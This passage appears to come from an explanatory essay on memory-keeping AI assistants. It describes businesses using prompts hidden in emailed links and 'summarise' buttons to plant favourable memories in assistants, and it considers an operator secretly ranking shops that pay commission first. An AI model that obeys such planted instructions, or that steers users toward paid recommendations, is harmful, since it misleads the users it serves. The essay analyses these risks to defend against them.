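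*CAPTURE* asked a question in about one of every 13 interactions. That would be far too often for an assistant that takes in new observations all day, so GUMBO should probably ask only when a doubtful proposition would change a suggestion. The question should also name the source, to give the user a reason to be suspicious. For example, GUMBO could ask "An email from an unknown sender says you have an account at this bank. Do you?" instead of "Shall I update your bank details?", which helps the phisher.

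### When the company behind the assistant has something to sell

Planting beliefs in AI assistants is already a marketing technique. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts in links sent by email that tried to make assistants remember a company favourably. They came from 31 real businesses, and many were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Microsoft counted attempts, whose success varied between assistants. It advises users to check what their assistant remembers and delete anything suspicious, but a user who clicked such a button weeks ago may not recognise the resulting memory as an advertisement.

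These companies are outsiders, and the company that runs the assistant can try to block them. That company doesn't need to plant anything itself, because it writes the assistant's instructions and controls how the assistant ranks options. If it earned a commission from the $80 shop, it could rank that shop first. Source tracking would find no hostile content, and the company would be the one running the filters. Wang and colleagues distinguish their attack from this situation, and cite research in which assistants with promotional goals influenced which products people chose.

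Protection against the assistant's own company has to come from something the company doesn't control, such as rules that require it to disclose commissions, or independent tests of whether the assistant's recommendations favour shops that pay. Shaikh and colleagues warn that companies could use GUMs for advertising and persuasion, which is one reason they favour local processing. With an open model running at home, no company could favour the $80 shop for a commission. But the model would still read the shop's web page, including any instructions the shop had put there.
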